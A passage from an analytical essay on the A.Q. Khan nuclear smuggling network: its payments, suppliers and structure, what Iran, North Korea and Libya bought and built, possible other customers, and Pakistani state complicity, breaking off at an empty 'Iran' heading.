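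Meyer opened a Swiss account and, according to Wisser, received 38 million rand, or about $6 million. The network also sent him instruments and materials it had already paid for. Wisser admitted to a commission of about €1 million, paid in three instalments into accounts in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein. German investigators suspected he had received up to ten times as much. He later gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand as proceeds of his crimes, which included sales to Pakistan. The German warrant for Lerch accused him of taking $4.25 million.

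If these figures are right, they and SCOPE's 13 million ringgit add up to about $15 million, less than a fifth of what Tahir said he handled. The rest had to cover the Turkish equipment, the machine tools, the nuclear material, the weapon documents and the shipping. It is unclear how much Khan and Tahir kept, but it could have been a great deal. Someone selling a copy of stolen AI model weights would have almost no suppliers to pay and could keep nearly the whole price.

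The payments also revealed information that the network had tried to conceal. In May 2003, when two visitors who called themselves Egyptians spent a week inspecting the plant, Tradefin had still not been told who the customer was. (According to the charge sheet, Wisser arranged an inspection by two Libyans in June 2002, which may be a different visit or the same one misdated.) Meyer gave the visitors a list of questions, including who would receive the system, but got no answers. Shortly afterwards he received another payment. Wisser told German police that "an alarmed Meyer" had come to him because the money was from Libya.

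### Who knew what it was for

Participants fell roughly into three groups: those who knew both the purpose and the buyer, those who knew only the purpose, and those who knew neither. How much a participant knew depended mostly on how recognisable his part of the work was.

SCOPE's staff could plausibly not have known that they were making centrifuge parts. The parts resembled ones used in the oil industry and in water treatment, and when the police showed Malaysia's nuclear experts photographs of them, the experts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. Urs Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file.

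SCOPE admitted making the parts but, as Dawn reported, said it believed they were for oil and gas. The Malaysian police, who were investigating a company linked to their own prime minister's family, accepted this. American officials reportedly did not. Still, Tinner would not have needed to remove the drawings if everyone at the factory had known what the parts were for. Breivik and Toft think that probably only a few people in each workshop knew the real end use.

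Meyer could not have been ignorant of what he was building at Tradefin, and he admitted that he knew. He had worked in an enrichment programme, and South Africa's statement to the IAEA's board identified what police found at Tradefin as systems that the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists specifically as enrichment equipment (Minty, 2007). His lawyer said that Meyer did not know which country the equipment was for. Tahir helped keep that from him. When Wisser brought Meyer to Dubai to introduce him, Tahir refused to see him and told Wisser to pass on payment requests by telephone.

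Wisser and Geiges said at first that they thought they were working on a water-purification plant. Tahir had told Wisser that the pipes were for a refinery. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser said. He pleaded guilty in 2007. *Aq Khan Trial* (2007), a cable from the US Embassy in Pretoria, reports that he acknowledged having worked with Khan, Tahir and Lerch. Geiges said in a 2006 BBC documentary that he had known the plant was for Libya, and the Mail & Guardian later reported that he admitted five charges.

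The network didn't need a very good cover story for most suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein argue that many firms had little reason to check what they were told, whether out of conscience or fear of punishment. The work was probably legal, and a supplier who asked too many questions might lose the contract.

### The parts that never came

The L-2 shipments to Libya never included the rotating parts, although the network had tried to make them. In November 2000, Tradefin received a machine for forming the rotors from Gulf Technical Industries. Meyer's lawyer said the project failed because the special steel was not available in South Africa. The machine stood idle until December 2001, when Meyer sent it back to Dubai. American investigators later found it in Libya. Tahir signed the contract with SCOPE in December 2001 as well, but SCOPE had neither the skill nor the equipment to make rotors.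 None of these accounts names another workshop that took on the job.

Albright and Hinderstein suggest that Libya may have changed its plan and intended to make the missing components itself in Workshop 1001. The machine's last journey is consistent with this. That plan would have left the hardest job to the least experienced participant, since Libya had failed to produce a working centrifuge in a decade of attempts. The network had supplied manufacturing instructions for most of the parts, but Libya lacked the tacit knowledge to follow them.

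Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years if nobody had interfered. That would have required solving the rotor problem, and there is no sign that anyone was close. The division of labour may have made this harder to see, because most workshops were delivering what they had promised. A customer receiving crates every few months could easily have thought the project was on schedule.

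### One boss or several hubs

Albright and Hinderstein describe the network as "headed by" Khan but place several of its leaders outside Pakistan, in countries from Switzerland to Malaysia. Tahir told the police that it was "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy". He had an obvious interest in saying so, because many people regarded him as Khan's deputy. The disagreement matters for predicting what would happen if one person were removed.

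If Khan ran a hierarchy, removing him should have stopped the business, because nobody else could have accepted an order or released a design. Losing a middleman or workshop would only have delayed it while Khan found another. If the network was a loose set of firms with several hubs, the other hubs could have carried on without him as long as they had the drawings and a customer.

Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, proposes a star, with the Pakistani state rather than Khan as the supplier at the centre and the buyers at the points. Montgomery argues that buyers such as Libya depend on the centre for tacit knowledge, so the best way to break up the network is to get Pakistan to stop supplying them. The paper is partly a reply to the view that decentralised networks made determined buyers unstoppable without aggressive export controls or regime change. *Proliferation Rings*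 (Braun and Chyba, 2004) had taken a gloomier view of the same trade, describing a ring in which Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and others exchanged technology, weapon designs and missiles. Such a ring has no single centre, so its members could go on trading if one of them dropped out.

The L-2 order offers some evidence on these predictions, but it is not a clean test of any of them. Khan's dismissal from KRL did not stop the order. Tahir signed the SCOPE contract nine months later, and the parts began to arrive a year after that. The order therefore did not depend on Khan's official position, but he was still part of the network and was still meeting the Libyans in this period.

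The network could easily replace people and firms that did ordinary engineering. When the plan to make parts in Turkey fell through, Tahir found SCOPE. According to the police report, he recommended Urs Tinner for the job there after Griffin, who had prepared a feasibility study, proved unsuitable. But two years after the rotor work in South Africa failed, the network had still found no substitute. That supports Montgomery's emphasis on tacit knowledge. It also complicates the description of the network as a star, since even with Khan at its centre, the network could not supply that knowledge wherever it was needed.

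Tahir may have been as hard to replace as Khan. He hired SCOPE, paid Meyer, arranged the Turkish shipments and signed the false contract, and he kept the suppliers apart, so few of them could have taken over his work. After the BBC China was seized, Wisser went to Dubai for instructions, then texted Meyer to destroy the plant, but Meyer considered it a work of art and refused. The 11 containers sat in a corner of his factory until police arrived in September 2004. By then Malaysia had detained Tahir and Libya had given up its programme, so it is impossible to tell which event left the plant stranded.

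The IAEA probably described the network most accurately. It found that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted manufacturing to firms in other countries. On this view, the network had one centre for technology, around Khan, and at least one for business, around Tahir. Removing either man would have badly disrupted an order as large as Libya's.

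Much of the evidence for Tahir's importance comes from Tahir himself, who was selective about what he disclosed. He told the police that he had started working with Khan in 1994 or 1995, though other accounts put him at the Dubai meeting with Iran in 1987. He mentioned South Africa only as a place where Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes, although a nearly complete plant was stored there in containers. He may also have left out other branches, in which case the network was less centralised than it now appears.

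MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, counts middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries and notes that courts have convicted very few of them. She concludes the case confirmed that a non-state actor could procure and sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. Khan's network sold such a programme but had not managed to procure all of it, since the centrifuges had no rotors. Whether Khan counts as a non-state actor depends on how much his government knew.

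The number of people still free worried Albright and Hinderstein too. They thought the network's designs and manuals, which are easy to copy and hide, could become the core of a new network. At Tradefin, police found five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs, along with a videotape of the inside of Khan's laboratory. The network had left all this in the factory although Tahir had refused even to meet its owner. Anyone who started again from those papers would still have needed someone who could make the rotors.

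## What Iran, North Korea and Libya bought and what they built with it

The Khan network's three known customers bought versions of the same two centrifuges, the P-1 and the P-2, and got very different results. Iran built an enrichment industry, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. North Korea is still adding enrichment plants. Libya paid many times what Iran did and never enriched any uranium.

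### Iran

Iran's contact with the network seems to have begun in 1985, two years before the Dubai deal. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, traces it to employees of Leybold-Heraeus, a German vacuum-technology company that had Khan as one of its best customers. Long negotiations led to the $3 million purchase of 1987, which Pollack says included a few sample centrifuges as well as designs.

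Breivik and Toft report that the one-page offer of 1987 went beyond enrichment to include equipment for turning enriched uranium back into metal and casting it, which a country needs for a bomb but not for ordinary reactor fuel. Iran denies having received any weapon design, but inspectors found a document there on related work. According to the IAEA, members of the network held more up-to-date papers of the same kind.

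A second deal followed in 1993 or 1994. Iran later told the IAEA that it had bought more centrifuges, and components for another 500, in 1994, 1996 and 1997. It received drawings of the P-2 in the same period. The two briefcases of cash that Tahir described, containing about $3 million, paid for at least part of the deal. The network also agreed to give technical advice, and meetings continued until at least 1999. Some of the machines were defective, and they still carried traces of uranium from Pakistan's plant. The Iranians were unhappy about paying full price for them.

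Some of what Iran received had been meant for Libya. Libya reached an agreement with Khan in 1991, but a UN embargo the next year left much of Libya's equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it, so the network had apparently resold to Iran what it could not deliver to Libya.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors who went there in 2003 found more advanced technology than they had expected, including a nearly finished cascade of 164 centrifuges. Iran had taken 16 years to get that far from its first purchase, about twice as long as Pakistan had needed to go from Khan's theft to highly enriched uranium.

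The network's deliveries account for only a small part of what Iran built afterwards. Parts for 500 machines would have filled about three cascades like the one at Natanz. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that by June 2025 Iran had almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that Iran could make up to ten bombs from the 60 per cent material if it decided to. Iran had not finished its first cascade at Natanz when the network collapsed, so it must have produced nearly all of this uranium without Khan. But Breivik and Toft cite testimony to the US Congress in 2006 that Iran had rebuilt a supply network from European and Russian firms and some of Khan's former associates.

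What remains of Iran's programme in late 2026 is very hard to determine. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant whose location the IAEA knew. They began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time targeting military command centres, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites bombed in 2025. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not discuss their return while the United States was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Later that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

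The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since the bombing. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, and the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the country will not send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). The IAEA also does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, is located or whether it contains any nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

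### North Korea

Much less is known about North Korea's purchases, because inspectors have never been able to examine what it received. Most of the evidence comes from Khan and the Pakistani government, and both had reasons to shape the story.

Khan gave several accounts of his dealings with North Korea. According to one that Pollack repeats, he told a senior general that North Korea had bought goods from him in the 1980s but had been unable to use them. In a December 2003 letter to his wife, he wrote that another general had taken $3 million from North Korea through him and then told him to hand over "some drawings and machines". The $3 million is the only price on record, and by Khan's account it was a bribe for the general. In a written statement to the Pakistani government, he reportedly admitted supplying discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and unenriched UF6.

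Musharraf confirmed part of this in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, where he wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges and coached its people in the technology. But a Pakistani official involved in the investigation said that North Korea had ordered P-1 components between 1997 and 2000, and an American intelligence source said the order was enough for about 2,000 machines. That many could start a plant, while two dozen would be samples to study and copy. Public evidence doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth. Western officials also say that Khan visited North Korea up to 13 times in the 1990s, when Pakistan was buying the missiles he allegedly traded the centrifuges for.

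North Korea also bought centrifuge materials on its own. A cargo of metal tubes on its way there in 2003 got no further than the Suez Canal, because Germany arranged the ship's interception. The tubes matched the outer casing of the G-2, the German Urenco centrifuge on which Pakistan based the P-2. The shipment suggests that North Korea was already trying to build P-2-type machines itself.

North Korea publicly denied having an enrichment programme. The American negotiator James Kelly reported that its officials had admitted to one at a meeting in 2002, but North Korea said they had not, and it was still denying the programme when Breivik and Toft wrote in February 2007. In late 2010 it showed American visitors what appeared to be a working centrifuge plant, which made the denials untenable. According to Pollack, the machines resembled the P-2. The resemblance supports Khan's admission, but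 visitors couldn't tell from the machines' appearance who had supplied the drawings or how many parts came with them.

North Korea has since expanded well beyond the plant it showed in 2010. It began building a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. When Kim Jong Un visited in June 2026, state media published photographs of centrifuge cascades on both floors, so North Korea had built and equipped the facility in about 18 months. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that the IAEA identified the building by comparing those photographs with satellite images and thinks it could hold up to 28 cascades. An enlarged annex at another site, Kangson, has also started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*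 (2026).

In the most recent assessment, on 18 November 2026, Grossi said that work on a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant had begun in mid-September and that the outside was complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The verification group VERTIC had estimated in June that North Korea's plants could together produce about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would be enough for about a dozen weapons a year by the measure Grossi applied to Iran's stock, adjusted for the higher enrichment. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so all these figures depend on photographs and satellite images. Grossi has said that the increase in production is "not easy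 to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

### Libya

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, said in 1975 that his country would soon be able to "buy an atom bomb and all its component parts". From the early 1980s a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop centrifuges at home, but they had not produced one that worked by the time he left in 1992. Libya turned down Khan's offer of January 1984 as too demanding, at a time when it was already struggling to build centrifuges itself.

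Senior Libyan officials met Khan again in late 1989 and in January 1991, and this time they reached an agreement. Drawings and components arrived that January, and in February Libya set up a committee of its scientists to evaluate them. The UN embargo of 1992 delayed the rest of the order.

Accounts written before 2008 often miss this period. In its December 2003 declaration, Libya dated its decision to pursue centrifuges to 1995 and did not mention earlier dealings with Khan. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that members of the network gave the IAEA information that contradicted this, and Libya then supplied a fuller history. The IAEA's September 2008 report draws on that history and checks it against shipping documents and interviews, so it is more reliable than earlier accounts where they disagree.

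The 2008 report also corrects some quantities. Breivik and Toft wrote that Libya had received about 1.5 tonnes of UF6, but the IAEA's final figure is about 2 tonnes. In August 2004 the IAEA wrote that the network had arranged the delivery to Libya of the parts required for 10,000 L-2 centrifuges, which could suggest that Libya had, or would soon have had, all the parts for them. In 2008 the agency stated that no rotating parts had arrived.

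Libya made more progress with the older L-1s, which arrived in 1997, but it did not successfully test one until October 2000. Libyan technicians then began installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Together these would have used fewer than half of the 220 centrifuges that Libya had received whole or in parts. In April 2002, before any of the cascades was complete, Libya moved the equipment elsewhere for security reasons. It told the IAEA that it had never put nuclear material through the cascades.

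Even a finished enrichment plant would have needed a steady supply of UF6, and Libya could not make any. It had bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981. In 1986 it acquired modules for a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the plant was not designed to produce UF6, and Libya only partly assembled it. The two tonnes of UF6 from the network came in three cylinders. One of the small cylinders contained depleted uranium, which is a poor starting material for enrichment because it has less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

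The origin of this UF6 matters because one of Khan's customers may have supplied another. American intelligence officials attributed it to North Korea because traces of plutonium on the outside of a cylinder matched samples from Yongbyon. Critics, including the Carnegie Endowment, replied that the traces showed only where the cylinder had been. The Malaysian police, citing American and British intelligence, reported instead that the material was flown from Pakistan. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the cylinders' route but not their origin.

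The network, which Libya paid about $85 million to $100 million, had also given it documents on making a bomb. To find out whether Libya could have used them, inspectors visited military research institutes, universities and workshops, including some that worked on missiles. They found no sign of weapons work and concluded that the facilities were not suited to designing or making bomb components. Libya's factories could not have made a weapon from what it had bought, even with the uranium.

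### What a design was worth

Comparing the three countries shows how much engineers matter, but it is not a controlled experiment because the countries also received different goods and had different amounts of time.

The goods were often bad. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist then at Princeton University, told Pollack that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including incomplete or rejected drawings and broken parts. Kemp said that politicians in Iran and Libya trusted Khan's reputation, but their technical experts soon realised they would have to reinvent the centrifuge. Poor drawings must have caused some of the delay in both countries, and a buyer with a complete and accurate set would presumably have moved faster. But Khan cheated both countries, so the bad goods do not explain why Iran eventually succeeded and Libya did not.

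Time explains part of the difference. Libya gave up its programme only six years after acquiring assembled centrifuges. Iran had no known cascade six years after its own first purchase either, and it was about to go back to the network for more parts. Libya might have got further if it had continued, but the IAEA's findings suggest that time was not the main obstacle. Libya needed three years to make one machine work, even though it started with 20 assembled ones, and it had no industry that could make the missing rotors or produce the UF6.

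Pakistan is a useful comparison because it started from a stronger position than Khan's customers. Khan had worked with the original designs, and his suppliers had made parts for Urenco, but the Kahuta plant was not fully operational until 1984. Breivik and Toft write that it had technical problems for which Pakistan could not buy a solution, and that political pressure for quick results led to shortcuts and broken centrifuges. If Khan's own laboratory had to learn through such failures, a customer with second-hand parts and a few training sessions could hardly have avoided doing the same.

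North Korea is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. If Khan told the general the truth, North Korea bought centrifuge technology in the 1980s and could not use it. By 2010 it had a plant of P-2-type centrifuges that appeared to be running. In between, it received more equipment and some coaching, and its engineers gained another two decades of experience, including work on the plutonium weapon they tested in 2006. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from the better purchase. But the later purchase was very valuable to North Korea, which had become able to use it, while the first seems to have had little value when it was made.

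Khan held a version of this view. In early 2004 he wrote that he had never seriously believed the Iranians and Libyans could master the technology, because they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. This was convenient for him to say under arrest, and he had taken their money for years. He was also wrong about Iran. He had judged it by what it could do when it bought the designs, but a country can train engineers and build workshops over 15 or 20 years if its government keeps paying for them.

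Buying from the network saved Iran some important steps. Iran got a centrifuge design that was known to work, so it did not have to spend years choosing between designs. It also got sample parts to measure and copy, and the names of companies that could supply more. It then had to learn to make the machines reliably, build thousands of them and produce the gas to feed them. Libya received more of the same kind of help but never learned to make the machines reliably. A purchased design therefore seems to have been most useful to a state that might eventually have built centrifuges without it.

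### Offers that failed and customers nobody has confirmed

Iraq is the best-documented case of a state that considered an offer from Khan but did not buy. According to Pollack, Khan's intermediary promised Iraq in 1990 an "A.B.", meaning an atomic bomb, in about three years for $150 million. The $5 million in other accounts was only the advance, so the $150 million may be the cost of the whole programme. Iraqi officials suspected an American sting operation. Breivik and Toft write that Iraq declined, whereas Pollack writes that the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its deliberations. Both could be true if the Iraqis were still trying to check the offer when the war began.

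Iraq also had less reason than Libya to take the risk, because German companies and engineers were already helping it build centrifuges adapted from Urenco designs. The papers describing Khan's offer came to light in 1995 after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country. Pakistan and Iraq both denied that the papers were genuine, but each had an obvious motive to do so. Iraq may have bought something from Pakistan earlier. German intelligence concluded in 1991 that Iraq had obtained information from Pakistan in the late 1980s on melting and casting uranium.

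The evidence on Syria is contradictory. Khan reportedly went there several times in the 1990s and seems to have proposed a weapons programme. Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, denied any meetings but said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that the network had approached both Syria and Egypt and that nothing came of the talks. But a witness at a US congressional hearing in 2006 said that the CIA had revealed a sale to Syria. IAEA investigators thought they had a strong lead when satellite photographs showed a building in north-eastern Syria that resembled the plans for Libya's centrifuge plant, but the building was a cotton-spinning factory.

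There is little evidence about Egypt beyond the reported approach. Ephraim Halevy, a former head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, suggested in 2005 that Syria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia might have received nuclear information from the network, but he did not say which. The evidence about Saudi Arabia is circumstantial and points more to the Pakistani government than to Khan. Lerch's associates also tried to interest South Africa in the late 1980s, when it already had its own centrifuge programme. South Africa cancelled that programme in 1991.

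Khan travelled to 18 countries in Asia and Africa between 1997 and 2003. People who knew him said he rarely travelled only for pleasure, so investigators have treated his itinerary as a list of possible customers. But some of these countries may have interested him as sources of uranium or places to do business. A visit proves little without evidence of a shipment or payment.

Some shipments, however, had no known customer. The IAEA found records of goods from Tahir's operation that did not match anything recovered in Libya, Dubai, Malaysia or places in between. Olli Heinonen, who led its investigation, told Pollack that members of the network referred to "the fourth customer" and that the agency never learned whom they meant. But missing goods don't necessarily mean another buyer. When Libya reported in 2004 that some of its centrifuge components had never arrived, a US State Department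 official gave three possible explanations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the suppliers, or a third party had them. Some complete P-2s were on their way to Libya when it renounced its programme, and the network stopped them in Dubai. Tahir said they had been destroyed, but Breivik and Toft find this hard to believe because the machines were so valuable.

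Pollack argues that the fourth customer was India, the country Pakistan had built its bomb to deter. He admits this sounds absurd but offers several pieces of evidence. Besides Pakistan, only India, Iran and North Korea are known to operate similar centrifuges. India was experimenting with advanced centrifuges by 1992, and its later newspaper advertisements for parts and the documents it gave to potential suppliers describe a machine very like the G-2. A South African court document also shows that Wisser, who later worked on Libya's plant, sold specialised equipment to India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s.

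Pollack's last piece of evidence is Khan's behaviour under interrogation. Khan first suggested that his foreign partners could have supplied both countries without either of them knowing. He later blamed an Indian connection inside the Dubai business, and Musharraf also wrote that India's programme might have its roots in the Dubai network. Pollack thinks Khan invented his explanations to cover a sale he knew about. He adds that Khan could have justified the sale to himself, because India already had plutonium weapons and Khan thought little of its enrichment work.

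There is fairly good evidence that someone in the network helped India, but much weaker evidence that Khan himself did. German engineers had given Iraq a Urenco-type design without any known help from Khan, so a machine resembling the G-2 could have reached India in the same way. Wisser offered centrifuge designs to South Africa at around the same time, which suggests that he could have sold them to India too. Khan's changing stories are poor evidence either way, because he blamed the army, himself and foreigners at different times for the network's sales in general. It is also unclear whether India would explain the missing shipments, since it was buying centrifuge parts almost openly and did not need a secret workshop in Malaysia.

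If Pollack is even partly right, the brokers were willing to sell to the worst enemy of Pakistan, their main client. Pakistan had given them business for years but had no way to ensure their loyalty.

### Evidence on terrorist buyers

All of the network's known buyers were governments. Khan visited Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, when al-Qaeda had its base there, but no evidence has emerged that he met the group or sold it anything. A terrorist organisation would also have struggled to use what he sold. Libya could not complete a small cascade with a state budget and a permanent staff, and a group in hiding would have had much more trouble. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA when the network collapsed, nevertheless considered terrorists with nuclear weapons a greater threat than states. Breivik and Toft think that private sellers might be more willing than governments to deal with such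 groups, but that acquiring enough equipment without detection would still be slow and expensive.

Al-Qaeda got nuclear advice from Pakistanis outside Khan's network. In August 2001 Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, two retired scientists from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, where they ran a charity. Mahmood had led Pakistan's enrichment project before Khan took it over in 1976, and he and Khan were not friends. According to accounts of the scientists' interrogation, bin Laden said he had access to some nuclear material and asked how to make a weapon with it. They told him that the material was unsuitable and that building a bomb would be very difficult. Pakistan detained both men that October, after the 11 September attacks, and later released them without trial. The United States put their charity on its list of terrorist organisations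 in December.

Neither man had designed weapons, and there is no public evidence that they gave bin Laden anything he could have used. But they reached him without a broker or a shipment, and export controls did not apply to their conversations with him.

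## Whether Khan sold on his own account or with state approval

Pakistan's government said it had known nothing of Khan's sales, and Khan agreed in his televised confession. Few specialists fully accept this, but they disagree about what happened instead. Khan may have been a private seller who deceived the state. Powerful officials may have known about the sales and let them continue. Or Khan may have been carrying out a policy that Pakistan's leaders had chosen but would not admit to.

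Clary argues that Khan sold on his own account. He found no proof that the state knew of the transfers and, as Dawn reported, thought the dangers to Pakistan "too great, the benefits too small" for it to have taken part. While Pakistan was still investigating its scientists, most foreign observers assumed that the military had authorised the sales, according to *Nuclear Watch Pakistan*, published by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI. They thought the military wanted either to raise money for its nuclear and missile programmes or to get missile technology in exchange.

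According to Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*, Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who worked on the Khan investigation, argues in a book that no single explanation covers every sale. Fitzpatrick likewise places Pakistan's complicity along "a spectrum". The evidence supports them, since it suggests that Khan dealt with Libya as a private business and that officials knew of his dealings with North Korea. Iran is harder to judge. Khan's first sale there was probably unauthorised, but some senior officials later wanted to help Iran and may have encouraged him.

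### What the state could and could not see

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job but cannot observe everything the agent does. The agent may then serve his own interests at the principal's expense. A common remedy is to reward results. Pakistan's leaders could see whether KRL had produced enriched uranium or tested a missile. They could not easily judge how many centrifuge parts the programme needed, so Khan could order far too many without anyone in government noticing.

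Pakistan's leaders gave up most of the ordinary ways of checking on Khan. General Zia ul-Haq, who ruled from 1977 to 1988, let him work with very little supervision as long as he produced results. Only the president could question what Khan's laboratory, KRL, imported or exported. Khan could spend as much as he liked, had the use of cargo planes and faced no customs inspection. His foreign travel was a state secret. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, the government encouraged him to do outside business so that KRL would need less public money. The lack of checks made sense while his job was to evade foreign export controls, because customs records and audits could have exposed his suppliers, but it also let him export without leaving records.

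KRL was heavily guarded, but the guards' task was to keep foreign spies away from the laboratory and its purchases, and they all reported to Khan. Most were officers who had retired or were about to, and they could expect money and privileges for as long as he kept them on. Officials later said that the Directorate of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main military intelligence service, was also instructed to protect the nuclear programme, and that this did not include investigating what Khan sold.

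In 1989 the head of the ISI told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay clear of the ISI. *End of AQ network* (2009), a repost of a chapter of the IISS dossier, suggests that the president may have condoned the sales, or may have wanted to protect the smuggling on which Pakistan's own programme depended. A.Q. Khan used the same people in Dubai for both, so it would have been hard to investigate the sales without endangering the smuggling.

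PAEC, the rival atomic energy commission, had people who understood Khan's work well enough to check it. Zia encouraged its chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, to report on A.Q. Khan. PAEC repeatedly warned that he would cause a huge embarrassment, as did some of its younger scientists on loan to KRL. Because of the rivalry, officials attributed the warnings to jealousy and did not trust them. The rivalry also gave Khan a reason to hide his work from other Pakistanis as well as from foreigners.

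After Zia died in 1988, Khan also became harder to control because he now answered to several leaders. The president, the army chief and the prime minister competed for power until 1999, and Khan could act fairly freely if he did not antagonise all of them. The army took over coordination of the nuclear programme in 1993, but the officers responsible had no legal authority to audit KRL.

Khan's popularity protected him when the government did try to investigate him. In 1996 the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, ordered an audit of PAEC and KRL. KRL, unlike PAEC, had never been audited. Khan and his supporters resisted, and political leaders soon dropped the matter. Two years later, under American pressure, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered another inquiry, and the ISI produced hundreds of pages on Khan's property and bank accounts. A third investigation, under Musharraf in 2000, found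 $8 million in Khan's accounts, but a former official of the anti-corruption bureau said the bureau lacked the political power to prosecute a national hero. A trial could also have exposed Pakistan's suppliers and implicated other officials.

By the late 1990s, Pakistani officials could see much of what Khan was doing with his money. They could have known he was corrupt without knowing he was selling centrifuges, and some may have assumed the money was kickbacks from Pakistan's own purchases. But they had enough reason to ask where it came from. The principal-agent problem explains how Khan was able to start selling, but it doesn't explain as well why he stayed in his post for years after the warnings began, unless his superiors preferred not to find out.

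### Khan's confession and retractions

Khan gave at least two conflicting accounts within a few weeks. In late 2003, the heads of the ISI and of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces, questioned him at his house. He first denied everything, then reportedly said that every army chief since Zia had known and threatened to expose them all if the government indicted him. But on television on 4 February 2004, he said, "There was never ever any kind of authorization for these activities by the government," according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

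The television statement was part of a bargain. The government had considered a public trial, which might have revealed state secrets, and a closed one, which the cabinet rejected because Khan was popular. His lawyer then negotiated a signed confession and a request for clemency, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spoke in English, so his main audience was abroad. When Musharraf's power weakened a few years later, Khan began to retract the statement. Pollack reports that Khan told an interviewer the military had drafted it on Musharraf's orders and that he had agreed to read it only after inserting the words "in good faith". Khan needed a pardon from the government and so had a strong reason to clear it of blame, which makes the statement very weak evidence that the state was innocent.

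Khan had also prepared a different version for the press. In a letter of December 2003, he told his wife to give the details to Simon Henderson, a British journalist who had known him for years, if the government moved against him. Henderson later passed this letter, Khan's written confession and an ISI report to Fox News, which published them in 2011. In the confession, Khan came close to describing a state policy. He wrote that his dealings were "primarily meant to keep up our friendship" with countries that had helped Pakistan, according to Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology*.

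Khan wrote the letter and the confession, but that does not make their contents true. Jeffrey Lewis checked one of Khan's claims in *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk. Khan had written that North Korea already possessed a few nuclear weapons, citing a North Korean official who told him that the Russians had supplied 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955. Histories based on Soviet archives contain no hint of such a gift. Khan may have believed the official, but the story helped him because it implied that his centrifuges had made little difference. Lewis took it as evidence that Khan would say almost anything to escape responsibility.

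Albright and Brannan's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* (2010) also questions Henderson's objectivity, because he had wanted Khan's cooperation for a biography. Fox published only some of the papers Henderson had shown the Washington Post, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (2011).

Musharraf's account is no more impartial than Khan's. He said that he had long suspected Khan but that the United States gave him no evidence of the sales until autumn 2003. Yet he wrote in his memoir that in early 1999, as army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He questioned Khan, who denied it, and nothing further happened. Khan later named Musharraf among the army chiefs who knew of the deals with North Korea. Each man could clear himself by blaming the other, so the dates of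 the sales and the movement of goods are better evidence than their statements.

### Iran

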